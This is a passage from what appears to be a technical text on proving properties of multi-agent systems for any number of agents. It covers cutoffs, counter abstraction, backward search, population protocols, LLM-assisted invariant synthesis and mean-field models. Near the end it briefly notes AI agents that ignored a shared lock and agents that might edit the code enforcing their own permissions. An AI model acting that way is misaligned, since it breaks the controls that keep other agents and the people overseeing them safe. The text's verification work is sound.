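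A log that every agent reads removes most of this independence. If the model includes the full text of the log, each new post changes what all the agents see, so no two posts commute. Partial-order reduction therefore can't merge any of the 168 million transcripts in the earlier example of five agents. If their 15 posts were independent, the checker would need to visit only 16 joint states.

Besides leaving the text out of the model, the engineer can change the system to publish posts in rounds, sorting each round by sender name. Posts in the same round would then commute, because all agents would see the same text whichever post arrived first. However, every agent would have to wait for the slowest one in each round.

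## Proving a property for any number of agents

Symmetry reduction and partial-order reduction reduce the computation needed to check a group of a fixed size. The goal of parameterised verification is instead to prove a property of an agent template for every number of agents, n.

Checking one size after another eventually finds any violation, but never ends if there is none. *Parameterised Verification for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2015) points out that stopping after a few successes is risky because extra agents may interfere in unpredictable ways. Suppose each agent claims one task in a shared list that has room for 16 claims, and a 17th claim overwrites the first. Every check with up to 16 agents passes, but with 17 agents, two can end up on the same task.

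### Why no algorithm works for every template

In *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, Apt and Kozen (1986) proved that the general problem is undecidable, because a large enough group of agents can act as the memory of a computer.

Esparza (2014) sketches the argument in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, using much the same construction as Kupferman and colleagues' PSPACE result. Each agent represents one cell of a Turing machine's tape. The tape in the PSPACE result had a fixed length, but here the number of agents is unlimited, so the tape can be as long as the computation needs.

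If the machine halts, it has used only finitely many cells, so a group with that many agents can reach a joint state in which an agent records the halt. If the machine never halts, no group can reach such a state. An algorithm that could verify "no agent ever records a halt" for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Suzuki showed in 1988 that the result holds even for identical agents with finitely many local states, arranged in a ring where messages travel in one direction. The agents pass around a token, a message that only one agent holds at a time and that can carry one of several values. Namjoshi (1998), in *Ameliorating the State Explosion Problem*, gives a simpler proof, from joint work with Emerson, in which the token carries only one bit.

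Namjoshi's ring simulates a machine with two counters, which is as powerful as a Turing machine if it can increase, decrease and test each counter for zero. Each agent stores one bit per counter, and a counter's value is the number of agents whose bit is "up". One agent runs the machine's program. To increase a counter, it sends an "increase" token around the ring. The first agent whose bit is "down" switches it to "up" and passes on a neutral token. If the "increase" token comes back unchanged, every bit for that counter is already "up" and the ring is too small, so the program stops. To test for zero, the agent running the program sends a "zero" token, which any agent with an "up" bit changes to "not zero". Namjoshi encodes these tokens as sequences of one-bit tokens.

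Researchers have therefore looked for ways to restrict the template so that an algorithm exists. One important restriction is to give agents no identities. Esparza notes that the tape construction needs identities, because an agent must know which others are its neighbours.

### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number c such that a property holds for every number of agents n if it holds in all systems with up to c agents. Once someone has proved a cutoff for a class of templates, an ordinary model checker can determine whether the property holds for every n by checking only the systems with up to c agents.

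*Reducing Model Checking of the Many to the Few* (Emerson and Kahlon, 2000) gives cutoffs for agents whose transitions depend on guards, which are conditions on the other agents' local states. A conjunctive guard requires all the other agents to be in certain states. In the paper's example, an agent may start working only if every other agent is idle or waiting. This is the lock example, but it needs no separate variable for the lock because the lock is free exactly when no agent is working.

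If two of 100 agents following these rules can end up working at once, the same two agents can reach that violation alone. Removing the other 98 from the run leaves every remaining step possible, because a condition on all other agents is easier to meet when there are fewer of them. In the other direction, a large group can copy any run of two agents if the rest stay idle, provided that an idle agent never blocks anyone. Mutual exclusion therefore holds for every n exactly when it holds for two agents. With this theorem, the earlier search over eight joint states proves mutual exclusion for groups of any size.

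A disjunctive guard requires at least one other agent to be in a certain state, for example a reviewer that has approved a change. Removing agents could remove the one that made a step possible, so Emerson and Kahlon keep one representative for each local state that any of the other agents ever reaches. Each representative takes the shortest route to its state and stays there. Whenever a guard is true in the large system, a representative is already in place to make it true in the small one. If the template has k local states, the cutoff is k + 1 for properties of single agents and k + 2 for properties of pairs.

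These cutoffs grow with the template, so the search can still be exponential in the number of local states. For disjunctive guards, Emerson and Kahlon give a faster method for properties that must hold on every run:

1. Find all the local states that an agent can reach in a group of any size.
2. Delete the transitions whose guards need a state outside this set.
3. Remove the guards from the remaining transitions and check the property on one agent, or on two if it concerns pairs.

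Starvation is harder than mutual exclusion under conjunctive guards, because a group can deadlock and removing agents may remove the ones that were blocking the rest. Emerson and Kahlon give a cutoff of k + 1, which is four for the lock. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, a survey by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, gives 2k + 1, which is seven. The larger figure is safer because the argument for k + 1 keeps only one agent for each local state in the deadlock, but two agents in the same state may be blocking each other, and either could move if the other were gone. This makes no difference for the lock, since an agent can already starve in a group of two. Bloem and colleagues also report that the problem becomes undecidable if a template may use both kinds of guard.

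#### Token rings

For rings, there are cutoffs that don't depend on the template at all. Namjoshi requires that the token carries no data, that it travels in one direction, and that every agent holding it eventually passes it on. The cutoff then depends only on which agents the property mentions:

| The property concerns | Example | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | every waiting agent eventually works | 2 |
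| Each agent and the next one | no two neighbours eat at once | 3 |
| Any two agents | no two agents ever work at once | 4 |
| Each agent, the next one and any third | tasks start in order around the ring | 5 |

Four agents are enough for pairs because a stretch of agents outside the pair behaves like a single agent. The token enters the stretch, stays for a while and leaves. For two agents in a ring of 100, it therefore matters only whether other agents lie between them in each direction. The second agent may come directly after the first, directly before it, or be separated from it by others on both sides. A ring of four contains all three arrangements.

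In the formal proof, a joint state of one ring matches a joint state of the other if the chosen agents have the same local states and the token is with the same chosen agent or in the corresponding gap. Whenever one ring makes a move that affects a chosen agent, the other can make the same move, possibly after passing the token through a gap. The two rings are therefore stuttering equivalent, as in partial-order reduction, and satisfy the same properties written without "next".

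Properties that use "next" can distinguish rings of different sizes, because "next" can be used to count agents. If every agent passes the token on immediately, "the token returns within five steps" holds only in rings of up to five agents. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, exclude "next" for this reason when they derive cutoffs for properties about what agents know.

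To use a cutoff, we need to know its size, not just that it exists. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) considers networks of any shape and properties that describe each run separately. For any fixed number of agents that the property mentions, there is a cutoff. But for some network shapes, no algorithm can decide all such properties, because the size of the cutoff can't be computed. Some branching-time properties of two agents have no cutoff.

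### Counting up to a limit

Symmetry reduction can replace a list of identical agents with an exact count of the agents in each local state, but if n is unlimited, there are infinitely many possible counts. Counter abstraction caps each count, so only finitely many values are possible. The coarsest version records only whether each local state has no agents or at least one.

This is too coarse for mutual exclusion, since "at least one working" could mean one or two. It also causes a false alarm, because when a working agent releases the lock, the model has to allow for another agent still working. The model therefore contains a joint state in which the lock is free while an agent is working, and from there a second agent can take the lock.

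Recording only whether each local state has no agents, one agent, or two or more solves the problem. The checker starts with two or more idle agents and a free lock. If one agent starts waiting, there may be one idle agent left or still two or more, so the checker follows both cases. The search ends after 14 capped joint states, none of which has more than one agent working. Every run of every group of at least two agents corresponds to a path through these states, so this is another proof for all n that no two agents work at once.

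The number of capped joint states depends on the template but not on n. Each local state has three possible counts, so a template with k local states has at most 3ᵏ capped joint states, multiplied by the number of states of whatever the agents share. For the 120 local states in *AgentVerify*, 3ᵏ is about 2 × 10⁵⁷.

False alarms can remain, especially for liveness properties. If each agent does one task and then stops for good, a group of n agents finishes after n tasks. But in the capped model, taking one agent away from "two or more" can leave "two or more", so the model allows agents to go on finishing tasks forever. The checker would wrongly report that the group may never finish. Raising the cap doesn't help, because the same loop appears at any cap.

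In some systems an algorithm can filter out such false runs. Emerson and Namjoshi, in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems*, consider one controller and any number of identical users that all move at the same tick. Their model records the controller's state and which local states the users occupy. It contains runs that no group of any size can carry out, so their result depends on filtering these out. They prove that it is decidable whether a property holds for every n, and that the problem is PSPACE-complete. If the agents move one at a time instead, the same problem is undecidable, even for simple safety properties.

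Agents may also hold data with no fixed limit, such as a ticket number. Clarke, Talupur and Veith (2006) address this with environment abstraction, which records capped counts and whether certain statements about the data are true. The resulting model is finite, so an ordinary model checker can search it.

### Searching backwards from the violation

A search can also avoid capping the counts by working backwards from the violation. It answers the coverability question, which is whether, for some n, the group can reach a joint state containing at least a given set of agents, such as two that are working.

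"At least two working" describes infinitely many joint states, since any number of other agents may be present. This set is upward-closed, meaning that adding agents to any joint state in the set gives another joint state in the set. The checker can therefore represent the whole set by storing only its smallest members. Here there are two, each with two working agents and no others, one with the lock free and one with it held.

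The checker next asks which joint states can lead into this set in one step, adds them, and repeats. For the lock, this works as follows:

1. Start with "at least two working". The step that can create this situation is a waiting agent taking the lock while another is already working. This adds "at least one working, at least one waiting, lock free".
2. A joint state of that kind can arise when an idle agent starts waiting. This adds "at least one working, at least one idle, lock free".
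3. A joint state of this last kind can arise when a working agent releases the lock and becomes idle while another is still working. But then at least two agents were working before the release, which step 1 already covers. The other possible steps also lead back only to joint states that the checker has.

No further descriptions appear, so these three cover every joint state from which two agents could end up working at once. The initial state, in which every agent is idle, fits none of them. Mutual exclusion therefore holds for every n.

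The same search finds the fault in the lock that agents check and take in separate steps. Before two agents can work, two must have checked the lock and found it free. Before that, two must have been waiting, and before that, two must have been idle while the lock was free. Every group of two or more agents starts in such a state. The chain has six steps, and reading it forwards gives the counterexample.

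#### Why the search ends

The method needs two conditions. First, adding agents must never take away an option that a smaller group had. Otherwise the earlier joint states might not form an upward-closed set, and its smallest members would no longer describe it. The lock with its own variable satisfies this condition, but Emerson and Kahlon's version does not, because an additional working agent stops others from starting. So an engineer may have to describe the same system differently for different methods.

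Second, the checker must eventually run out of new smallest members to find. Suppose there are two local states and the checker has stored (3, 5), meaning at least three agents in the first state and at least five in the second. Any new entry must have a first number below 3 or a second number below 5, because (3, 5) already covers everything else. If the checker kept adding entries forever, infinitely many of them would have the same small number in the same position. Among those entries, the other number would have to keep falling, which is impossible because counts can't go below zero. A similar argument works for any number of local states.

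Systems that meet both conditions are called well-structured. *Parameterized Verification of Coverability in Well-Structured Broadcast Networks* (2018) restates the general theorem that coverability is decidable for such systems if a program can compare joint states and compute the smallest ones that lead into a given set.

The argument shows that the search ends but gives no useful limit on how long it takes. After (3, 5), the next entry could be (2, 1,000,000), because lowering the first number by one allows the second to jump. With more local states, a jump in one number can make further jumps in others possible.

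The checker can also search many of these systems forward. When repeating the same steps can keep raising a count, the checker replaces that count with "any number". For the lock, the first entry has any number of idle agents. Agents can start waiting one after another, so the second entry has any number idle and any number waiting. One agent can then take the lock, which gives the third entry, and releasing it leads back to the second. The search ends with these three entries, and at most one agent is working in each. According to Esparza, this forward method can take far longer in the worst case than the backward one for agents that meet in pairs.

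### What each means of communication costs

For agents without identities, Esparza shows that the complexity of coverability depends mainly on whether a sender can be sure that somebody receives the message, and whether the group has, or can produce, a leader. A leader is one agent that plays a role no other agent can take. The table gives the complexity of checking that, for every n, no agent reaches a bad local state. It also includes results for rings and lines.

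| How the agents communicate | Cost of checking for every n |
|---|---|
| Pairwise meetings, all start alike | polynomial time |
| Pairwise meetings, one starts as a leader | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Pairwise meetings between neighbours in a line | undecidable |
| Shared variable without a lock, all start alike | polynomial time |
| Shared variable without a lock, with a leader | NP-complete |
| Shared variable with a lock | EXPSPACE-complete |
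| Broadcast to all agents | decidable, Ackermann-level |
| One-way ring, token without data | search of at most 5 agents |
| One-way ring, token with one bit | undecidable |

#### Agents that can copy one another

In a pairwise meeting, one agent sends a message, exactly one other receives it, and both change state together. If all agents start in the same local state, any number of them can copy what one agent has done, so any number can reach a local state that one agent can reach. The checker starts with a set containing only the initial local state. In each round, it adds every local state that an agent can reach from a state in the set, either alone or by meeting another agent whose state is in the set. The search ends when a round adds no new states, so the number of rounds is at most the number of local states.

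A leader makes this copying impossible, because there is only one leader. A lock has the same effect, since the first agent to take it can set the shared variable to "we have a leader" and act as the leader from then on.

EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The bound reflects how large a group may have to be before a fault appears. Esparza cites a construction by Lipton in which a template of size about n² can count to 2 to the power 2ⁿ, storing the count as the number of agents in a certain local state. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. So a fairly small template can in principle have a fault that appears only in groups too large to exist. The lock example also uses a shared variable with a lock, but its backward search ended almost immediately.

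*Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (Roupin, 2026) shows that the difficulty of verification depends on details of how the counters work. The agents share counters that they can raise and lower, like pools of permits. If all counters start at zero and no agent can test whether a counter is zero, the check takes polynomial time. If a counter may start at 1, the check becomes harder because the counter works like a free lock, singling out the first agent to lower it. If agents can test for zero and there are several counters, the problem is undecidable.

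#### Broadcast

In a broadcast, one agent sends a message and all the others react in the same step. Broadcast protocols are well-structured, so the backward search always ends, but its worst-case running time is comparable to the Ackermann function.

Repeated addition gives multiplication, repeated multiplication gives powers, and repeated powers give towers of powers. The Ackermann function moves up roughly one level of this sequence each time its input grows by one. A common version has the values 1, 3, 7 and 61 for the inputs 0 to 3, but for the input 4 its value is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3. No computer could finish a search of that length, so decidability is of no practical use in the worst case.

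Restricting the protocol can make verification much easier. *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for protocols in which no local state allows an agent both to send and to receive, so an agent waiting for a message can do nothing else until one arrives.

The table covers only safety properties. Bloem and colleagues report that liveness properties of individual runs are also decidable for pairwise meetings, but undecidable for broadcast. Branching-time properties are undecidable even for pairwise meetings.

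#### Networks, data and rounds

When agents can communicate only with their neighbours, whether a property can be verified for any number of agents can depend on the shape of the network. Delpy, Muscholl and Sutre (2026), in *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies*, study agents that meet in pairs in a tree, such as a coordinator with sub-coordinators that have their own workers. The problem becomes decidable if the tree's depth is limited, though it can require an extremely large amount of computation. It is also decidable at any depth if communication can switch between going up and down the tree only a limited number of times. For a fixed number of switches, it is EXPSPACE-complete.

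Bloem and colleagues report that safety is decidable for broadcasts that only neighbours hear, provided the network can't contain arbitrarily long paths. *The Complexity of Nested Reset Counter Systems* (2026) has since determined the exact complexity class for each limit on the network's depth.

All these results assume that each agent has finitely many local states. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) covers agents that store values from an unlimited range, such as names or ticket numbers. The problem is decidable if the system has just one shared place to store such a value, or if each agent has just one of its own.

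Another kind of unlimited data is a round number, which many distributed algorithms attach to their messages. *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) proves that checking such algorithms for every n is undecidable, although checking one fixed n is decidable. The paper also gives an exact translation into a system with finitely many counters. Existing symbolic model checkers can attempt to verify the translated system but may never finish.

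### Population protocols

In a population protocol, agents meet in pairs to compute an answer about the whole group. Angluin and colleagues introduced these protocols in 2004 with the example of birds that carry small sensors. The sensors must find out whether at least five birds have a fever, without knowing how many birds there are.

Each sensor stores a number from 0 to 5. The number starts at 1 if the sensor's bird has a fever and at 0 otherwise. When two birds meet and their sensors' numbers add up to less than 5, one sensor takes the sum and the other goes to 0. If the sum is 5 or more, both sensors go to 5, which stands for "yes". A sensor at 5 therefore spreads the answer to every sensor it meets.

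Correctness has two parts. The first is that no sensor may ever reach 5 if at most four birds have a fever. This is a coverability question, with up to four sensors starting at 1 and any number of others at 0. The property is easy to prove here, because a meeting changes the sensors' total only if two of their numbers add up to at least five, which can't happen when the total is four or less.

If at least five birds have a fever, every sensor must eventually show 5 and stay there. This is a liveness property, and it needs a fairness assumption because two groups of birds that never meet cannot combine their counts. Under the usual assumption, a joint state that remains reachable forever is eventually reached. As long as no sensor shows 5, at least two sensors hold numbers above 0, and they can meet and combine those numbers. Once one sensor shows 5, the others can all meet it.

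Such an argument is specific to one protocol. Esparza, Ganty, Leroux and Majumdar proved in 2015 that an algorithm can decide whether any given population protocol always settles on a consistent answer, whatever the size of the group. They also showed that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a system can reach one exact joint state, with no other agents present. Adding agents to that state produces a different one, so the target set is not upward-closed and the backward search doesn't apply. Roupin gives the current bounds for systems with counters but no zero tests, which are equivalent to pairwise meetings with a leader. Coverability is EXPSPACE-complete, while exact reachability is Ackermann-complete.

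## Using all-sizes proofs on swarms, protocols and AI agents

Researchers have proved that certain properties hold for any number of agents in models of rail signals, robot swarms and network protocols. Software automates most of the proving, but each tool accepts only certain kinds of agent template. To prove something similar about AI agents, an engineer first has to describe them with templates that one of these tools accepts.

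### Computing a cutoff automatically

In 2013, Kouvaros and Lomuscio presented a way to compute cutoffs for identical agents that share an environment. Kouvaros extended it to several roles in a tool called MCMAS-P, which works as follows:

1. The engineer writes a template for each role and one for the environment, and marks who takes part in each action. This can be one agent alone, one agent and the environment, two agents with different roles, all agents in a role, or everyone.
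2. The tool uses these marks to sort the system into one of three classes.
3. For two of the classes, the tool tests whether the environment is ready whenever a single agent wants to interact with it.
4. If the test succeeds, the tool computes a cutoff for each role.
5. An ordinary model checker, MCMAS, checks the property on systems up to the cutoff.

The test in step 3 is quick because it involves only the environment and one agent. The lock example passes because the lock is free to take when a lone agent is waiting, and held and able to be released when that agent is working. Mutual exclusion refers to two agents, so the cutoff is two, and searching the eight joint states is again enough to prove the property for every n.

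Kouvaros proved that if an environment passes the test, it always returns to its starting state before a different agent uses it, except for changes in which all the agents take part. This rules out a shared list on which agents claim tasks, because earlier claims stay on the list. The method treats claiming the first place and claiming the second as different actions. A lone agent is ready to take either action, but an empty list allows only the first, so the test fails.

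The table shows the three classes. In all of them, agents may also act alone.

| Who can act together | Cutoff for each role | Does the tool give an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent and the environment, or two agents with different roles | number of agents the property mentions, plus extra helpers | if the test succeeds |
| One agent and the environment, or everyone | number of agents the property mentions | if the test succeeds |
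| All agents in a role, or everyone | number of agents the property mentions | always |

When two agents with different roles meet, only one of them may change its local state, as when one agent reads another's approval. The helpers are extra agents, one for each local state that the unchanged agent can be in. Verification always produces an answer for systems in which whole roles act together, but these systems can't include the lock, because no agent can use the environment on its own. If a system fits none of the classes or fails the test, MCMAS-P uses a general procedure that may never finish.

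Kouvaros tried the tool on several standard examples. In the train example, trains share a tunnel as before, but some now have priority over the ordinary ones. In the foraging example, every robot should know when a food source has been found. The alpha algorithm is a method for keeping a swarm together. A robot that loses contact with the others should always regain it.

| System | Cutoff | Joint states | Time |
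|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 2 priority and 2 ordinary trains | 64 | under 1 second |
| Foraging | 2 robots and 3 food sources | 648 | under 1 second |
| Alpha algorithm | 3 robots | 177,243 | 532 seconds |

The alpha algorithm needed the general procedure, which spent 507 of the 532 seconds finding the cutoff.

For the trains, Kouvaros also ran the ordinary model checker on larger and larger groups. It took about two minutes for 40 trains and 22 minutes for 60, and could not finish 80 within an hour. The cutoff made these runs unnecessary, since checking four trains was enough to get the answer for any number.

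### Searching backwards with formulas

The backward search from the previous section does not need a cutoff, which is not always available. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) automated a search of this kind with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. A single formula, such as "two different agents are in the tunnel", describes the violation in groups of every size. The tool works backwards with such formulas instead of the smallest joint states that the earlier search stored.

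If agents move one at a time, the tool's "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are both reliable. The tool eventually finds any violation, but it may run forever on a safe system. Felli and colleagues proved that it always stops if neither the rules nor the property directly compares variables of two different agents. "Both agents have chosen the same file" is an example of such a comparison. If all agents move at once, a "safe" verdict is still correct, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. Unlike MCMAS-P, the method handles only safety properties.

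One example shows why checking a system with a single agent can mislead. Robots try to reach a target through one of two waypoints. A cannon can block one waypoint with a pulse and fire at the other, where each blast destroys at least one robot. A well-programmed cannon stops any robot that comes alone, but if two arrive together, one may survive and reach the target. The same program keeps every robot out, however, if all the agents act at once in each step.

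The tool verified the train example in 6.7 seconds, but took 58 seconds with four separate templates for ordinary trains. In the cannon example, it made over 800,000 calls to the solver with three robot templates and 4 million with four. The computation this method needs therefore grows quickly with the number of roles, even though each role can have any number of agents.

### Swarms that act at random

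Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* extends counter abstraction to agents whose actions have probabilities. Their tool builds a capped model that includes everything a large group can do, and possibly more. If the probability of a failure stays below a given limit in this model, it stays below that limit in every large group. The tool checks the smallest groups separately. If the probability exceeds the limit in the capped model, the result is inconclusive, because the behaviour responsible may be impossible in a real group.

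In one test, transmitters send messages over four channels while other agents try to jam them. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The tool found that the probability of failing to deliver six messages in 25 rounds is at most 19.35%, however many transmitters and jammers there are. This equals the chance of fewer than six successes in 25 attempts that each succeed with probability 0.3, so in the worst case the jammers always block the channel being used. With 45 rounds, the maximum falls to 0.26%.

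Another test shows that adding agents can make a failure almost certain. Robots move along a track and should stop in a target region. Some have an unreliable position sensor, and when one of them stops, it signals the robots without sensors to stop too. The tool found that each added sensor robot makes it more likely that at least one misjudges its position and stops the others too early. The capped model gives a limit of 100% for this probability, so it provides no guarantee. The same problem could arise in a group of AI agents where any member can trigger an action by all the others.

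### Agents that contain a neural network

All these templates describe agents that follow explicit rules. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, allows each agent to contain a neural network that interprets its observations. An ordinary program then determines which actions are available. Agents can notice that somebody has taken a certain action, but not who or how many. A verifier can therefore replace all but a few of the agents with a record of which local states the rest occupy.

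The test case is a game in which agents guard a colony. Guarding costs an agent two health points and resting restores one, but if nobody guards, everyone loses three. A trained network decides whether an agent volunteers to guard. The tool showed that two agents cannot both survive for three, four or five steps. In any group of three or more, at least two agents can survive that long. Survival isn't guaranteed for any group size, because volunteers may still choose to rest, and if nobody guards, the agents can lose all their health in the first step.

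The network had only two hidden layers of four neurons each, and the method covers only properties with a fixed time limit. Even so, one check over five steps took 37 minutes, and some others did not finish within an hour. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) has since verified properties without a time limit for neural agents with memory, though not for every number of agents. Language models are much larger than the networks in these experiments, so an all-sizes proof about AI agents still has to allow for any choice the language model might make.

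### Proof by inductive invariant

An engineer can also prove a property for every n without searching any joint states, by finding an inductive invariant. This is a statement that meets three conditions:

- It is true in every initial joint state.
- If it is true before a step, it is still true afterwards.
- It implies the property.

The first two conditions ensure that the statement is true in every reachable joint state, and the third ensures that the property is too.

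Mutual exclusion is true in every reachable joint state of the lock example, but it is not itself an inductive invariant. Consider a joint state in which agent 1 is working, agent 2 is waiting and the lock is free. Only one agent is working, so mutual exclusion holds, but agent 2 can now take the lock and start working too. The system can never reach this joint state, and the invariant has to rule it out. The following statement does:

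> At most one agent is working, and if an agent is working, the lock is held.

This is true at the start because every agent is idle. There are only three kinds of step to check:

- **An idle agent starts waiting.** This changes neither who is working nor the lock.
- **A waiting agent takes the lock.** The lock was free, so by the second half of the statement nobody was working. Now exactly one agent is working and the lock is held.
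- **A working agent releases the lock.** By the first half of the statement, it was the only one working. Now nobody is, so the statement is true even though the lock is free.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of agents, so it proves mutual exclusion for every n. The second case fails for the faulty lock. Agents check that lock in one step and take it in the next, so an agent can take it when it is no longer free.

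Checking a proposed invariant is usually much easier than finding one. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding invariants for real protocols has often taken experts weeks or months.

### Using a language model to find invariants

Cao and colleagues built a tool, IC3Syn, that divides this search into small questions for a language model. The tool starts with the property and looks for a joint state that satisfies it but can lead to a violation in one step. It then works backwards from that state to check whether the system could have reached it. If not, the language model suggests statements that would exclude the state.

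In the lock example, the tool might find a joint state where one agent is working, one is waiting and the lock is free. A good suggestion would be "if an agent is working, the lock is held". Other programs test each suggestion against the joint states that a small group can reach, and check that the protocol's steps preserve it. The tool discards any suggestion that fails and continues until the statements it has kept form an inductive invariant.

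Breaking up the problem makes a large difference. On a version of two-phase commit, in which computers vote on whether to carry out a transaction, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 failed 44 times to write a complete invariant. Many of its attempts wrongly claimed that an abort signal means somebody hasn't voted yes. A computer can vote yes and then crash, which also leads to an abort. Each failed attempt contained 13 to 26 statements, and the feedback didn't show which one was wrong. With IC3Syn, the whole search took 171 seconds and needed only two calls to the same model.

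The researchers tested the tool on 29 protocols for tasks such as locking, electing a leader and keeping databases consistent. Each method had ten minutes per protocol, or two hours for the two hardest.

| Method | Protocols solved, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker language model | 27 |
| IC3PO, an earlier tool without a language model | 26 |
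| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 23 |

The hardest protocol in the comparison manages membership changes in a group of database servers. IC3Syn solved it in 75 minutes, and none of the four earlier tools could solve it. The older tools were often faster on simple protocols. For example, IC3PO solved a lock server in under a second, while IC3Syn took a minute.

IC3Syn finds its invariants on small groups, so they might not hold for larger ones. Cao and colleagues used TLAPS, a program that checks proofs about TLA+ models, to prove that all 29 invariants hold for any number of participants. AI agents wrote most of these proofs with little human help.

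For protocols like these, finding the invariant and writing the proof no longer need to take weeks of expert work. People still have to describe the protocol, state the property and make sure both match the real system. The general problem remains undecidable, so no tool of this kind can succeed on every template. When the language model runs out of useful suggestions, IC3Syn can exclude the remaining bad joint states one by one. This guarantees an answer for the group size it is working on, but the invariant may be useless for larger groups.

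### Do AI agents fit a template?

Several of the AI agent groups described earlier consist roughly of a few roles, each copied many times. Carlini's 16 agents all claimed tasks by writing lock files, and the survey-paper task of Xia and colleagues had four researchers with the same job. As with symmetry reduction, the agents' prompts may differ if the proof treats the language model as choosing freely. But an all-sizes proof is of little use for a team with one planner, one programmer and one tester, because the number of agents in each role is fixed.

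The code repositories, task lists and group conversations that AI agents share all keep a record of earlier use, so they fail the MCMAS-P test if the model includes that record. An invariant can handle some of them. For task files like Carlini's, the invariant could be "an agent works on a task only if the task's file names that agent". Suppose an agent can create a file only if none exists for that task, each file names one agent, and only that agent can delete it, which it does as it stops work. Each of these steps then preserves the invariant, so two agents never work on the same task, however many agents and tasks there are.

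#### Agents that create other agents

A proof for every number of agents n normally assumes that n stays the same during a run. Kouvaros warns that such a proof does not cover agents that join or leave. If a train disappears while it is in the tunnel, the signal stays red and no other train can enter. An AI agent that crashes while holding a lock blocks the other agents in the same way.

We can model these events as extra steps. In the lock example, adding an idle agent or losing any agent doesn't break the invariant, so mutual exclusion still holds. However, the liveness property that every waiting agent eventually works no longer holds unless some other part of the system releases the locks of lost agents.

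For safety properties, an engineer can also start with n inactive agents, for any n, and model the creation of an agent as activating one of them. Every finite run creates finitely many agents, so some value of n is large enough for it. This works if new agents have roles that the model already contains. If an agent can invent a new role with new tools for its assistants, there is no fixed list of templates to verify.

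Assistants that report back to the agent that created them form a tree, and the problem that Delpy and colleagues studied becomes decidable when the tree has limited depth. Limiting how many times agents can delegate a task onwards would therefore make such a system easier to verify, as well as to control.

#### Agents with unlimited memory

Most of these methods require a template with finitely many local states, but an AI agent can keep adding to its notes, so it can have infinitely many. The methods still apply if the model leaves out the notes and allows every permitted action regardless of what the notes contain.

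The notes matter when the property depends on them. For example, "no invoice is paid twice" requires a record of which invoices the agents have paid, which can grow without limit. Kouvaros suggests simplifying such data until each template is finite, then applying an all-sizes method. If the rules treat all invoices alike, the model can follow one arbitrary invoice and record only whether the agents have paid it. A proof for that invoice then holds for all of them. In the real system, ordinary software should keep this record, since an agent may overlook or misread its own notes.

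#### Agents that rewrite their instructions

If the model already allows every permitted action, an agent can rewrite its prompt without affecting the proof. The proof fails if the agent can also change what it is permitted to do, for instance by editing the code that enforces the lock. An engineer could add to the model every action the agent might permit itself, but if one of those actions is working without the lock, mutual exclusion does not hold.

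One agent that ignores the lock, as some of Lin's did, is enough to break mutual exclusion in a group of any size. Some other properties can still hold when a few agents are faulty. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) presents methods for analysing this in robot swarms of unlimited size. For AI agents, such an analysis would also need a template for the faulty agents, which is hard to write if an agent can change its own permissions in ways nobody anticipated.

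## Mean-field approximation: replacing a large population by averages

Mean-field approximation replaces a large population with equations for the fraction of agents in each local state. Solving them takes as long for a million agents as for a hundred. Engineers can use the solution to estimate, for example, how many of a million agents will be waiting an hour from now. A proof that holds for any number of agents can show that no two ever hold the same lock, but it doesn't provide this kind of estimate. Mean-field results are approximate, and they describe what a large group typically does rather than everything it could do.

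### Deriving an equation

Suppose some agents in a group of n have picked up a habit, such as ending every message with a summary. At random times, twice an hour on average, each agent without the habit looks at a randomly chosen member of the group and copies the habit if that member has it. Each agent with the habit keeps it for a random time, one hour on average, and then drops it. The model has 2ⁿ joint states, or n + 1 after symmetry reduction.

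Let x be the fraction of agents with the habit. A randomly chosen member has it with probability x, so each agent without it picks it up at rate 2x. These agents make up a fraction 1 − x of the group, so copying raises x at rate 2x(1 − x). Dropping the habit lowers x at rate x. The overall rate of change, x′, is therefore

x′ = 2x(1 − x) − x = x(1 − 2x).

This is zero at x = 0 and at x = 0.5. x rises between those values and falls above 0.5, so it settles at 0.5 from any starting point except 0. If 10% of the agents start with the habit, the equation gives 20% after one hour, 32% after two and 49% after five.

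### Kurtz's theorem

The derivation treated averages as if they were certain. Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that this is justified in the limit of a large population. Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, state the theorem for models that meet these conditions:

- Agents in the same local state are interchangeable, and each step changes only a fixed number of agents.
- Other agents influence the rate of a step only through the fractions in each local state, and a small change in the fractions changes the rate only slightly.
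- As n grows, the fractions at the start approach fixed values.
- The run has a fixed, finite length.

For any margin of error, however small, the probability that the fractions differ from the equation's solution by more than that margin at any time during the run tends to zero as n grows. The theorem also relies on the agents choosing independently at random, given the current fractions.

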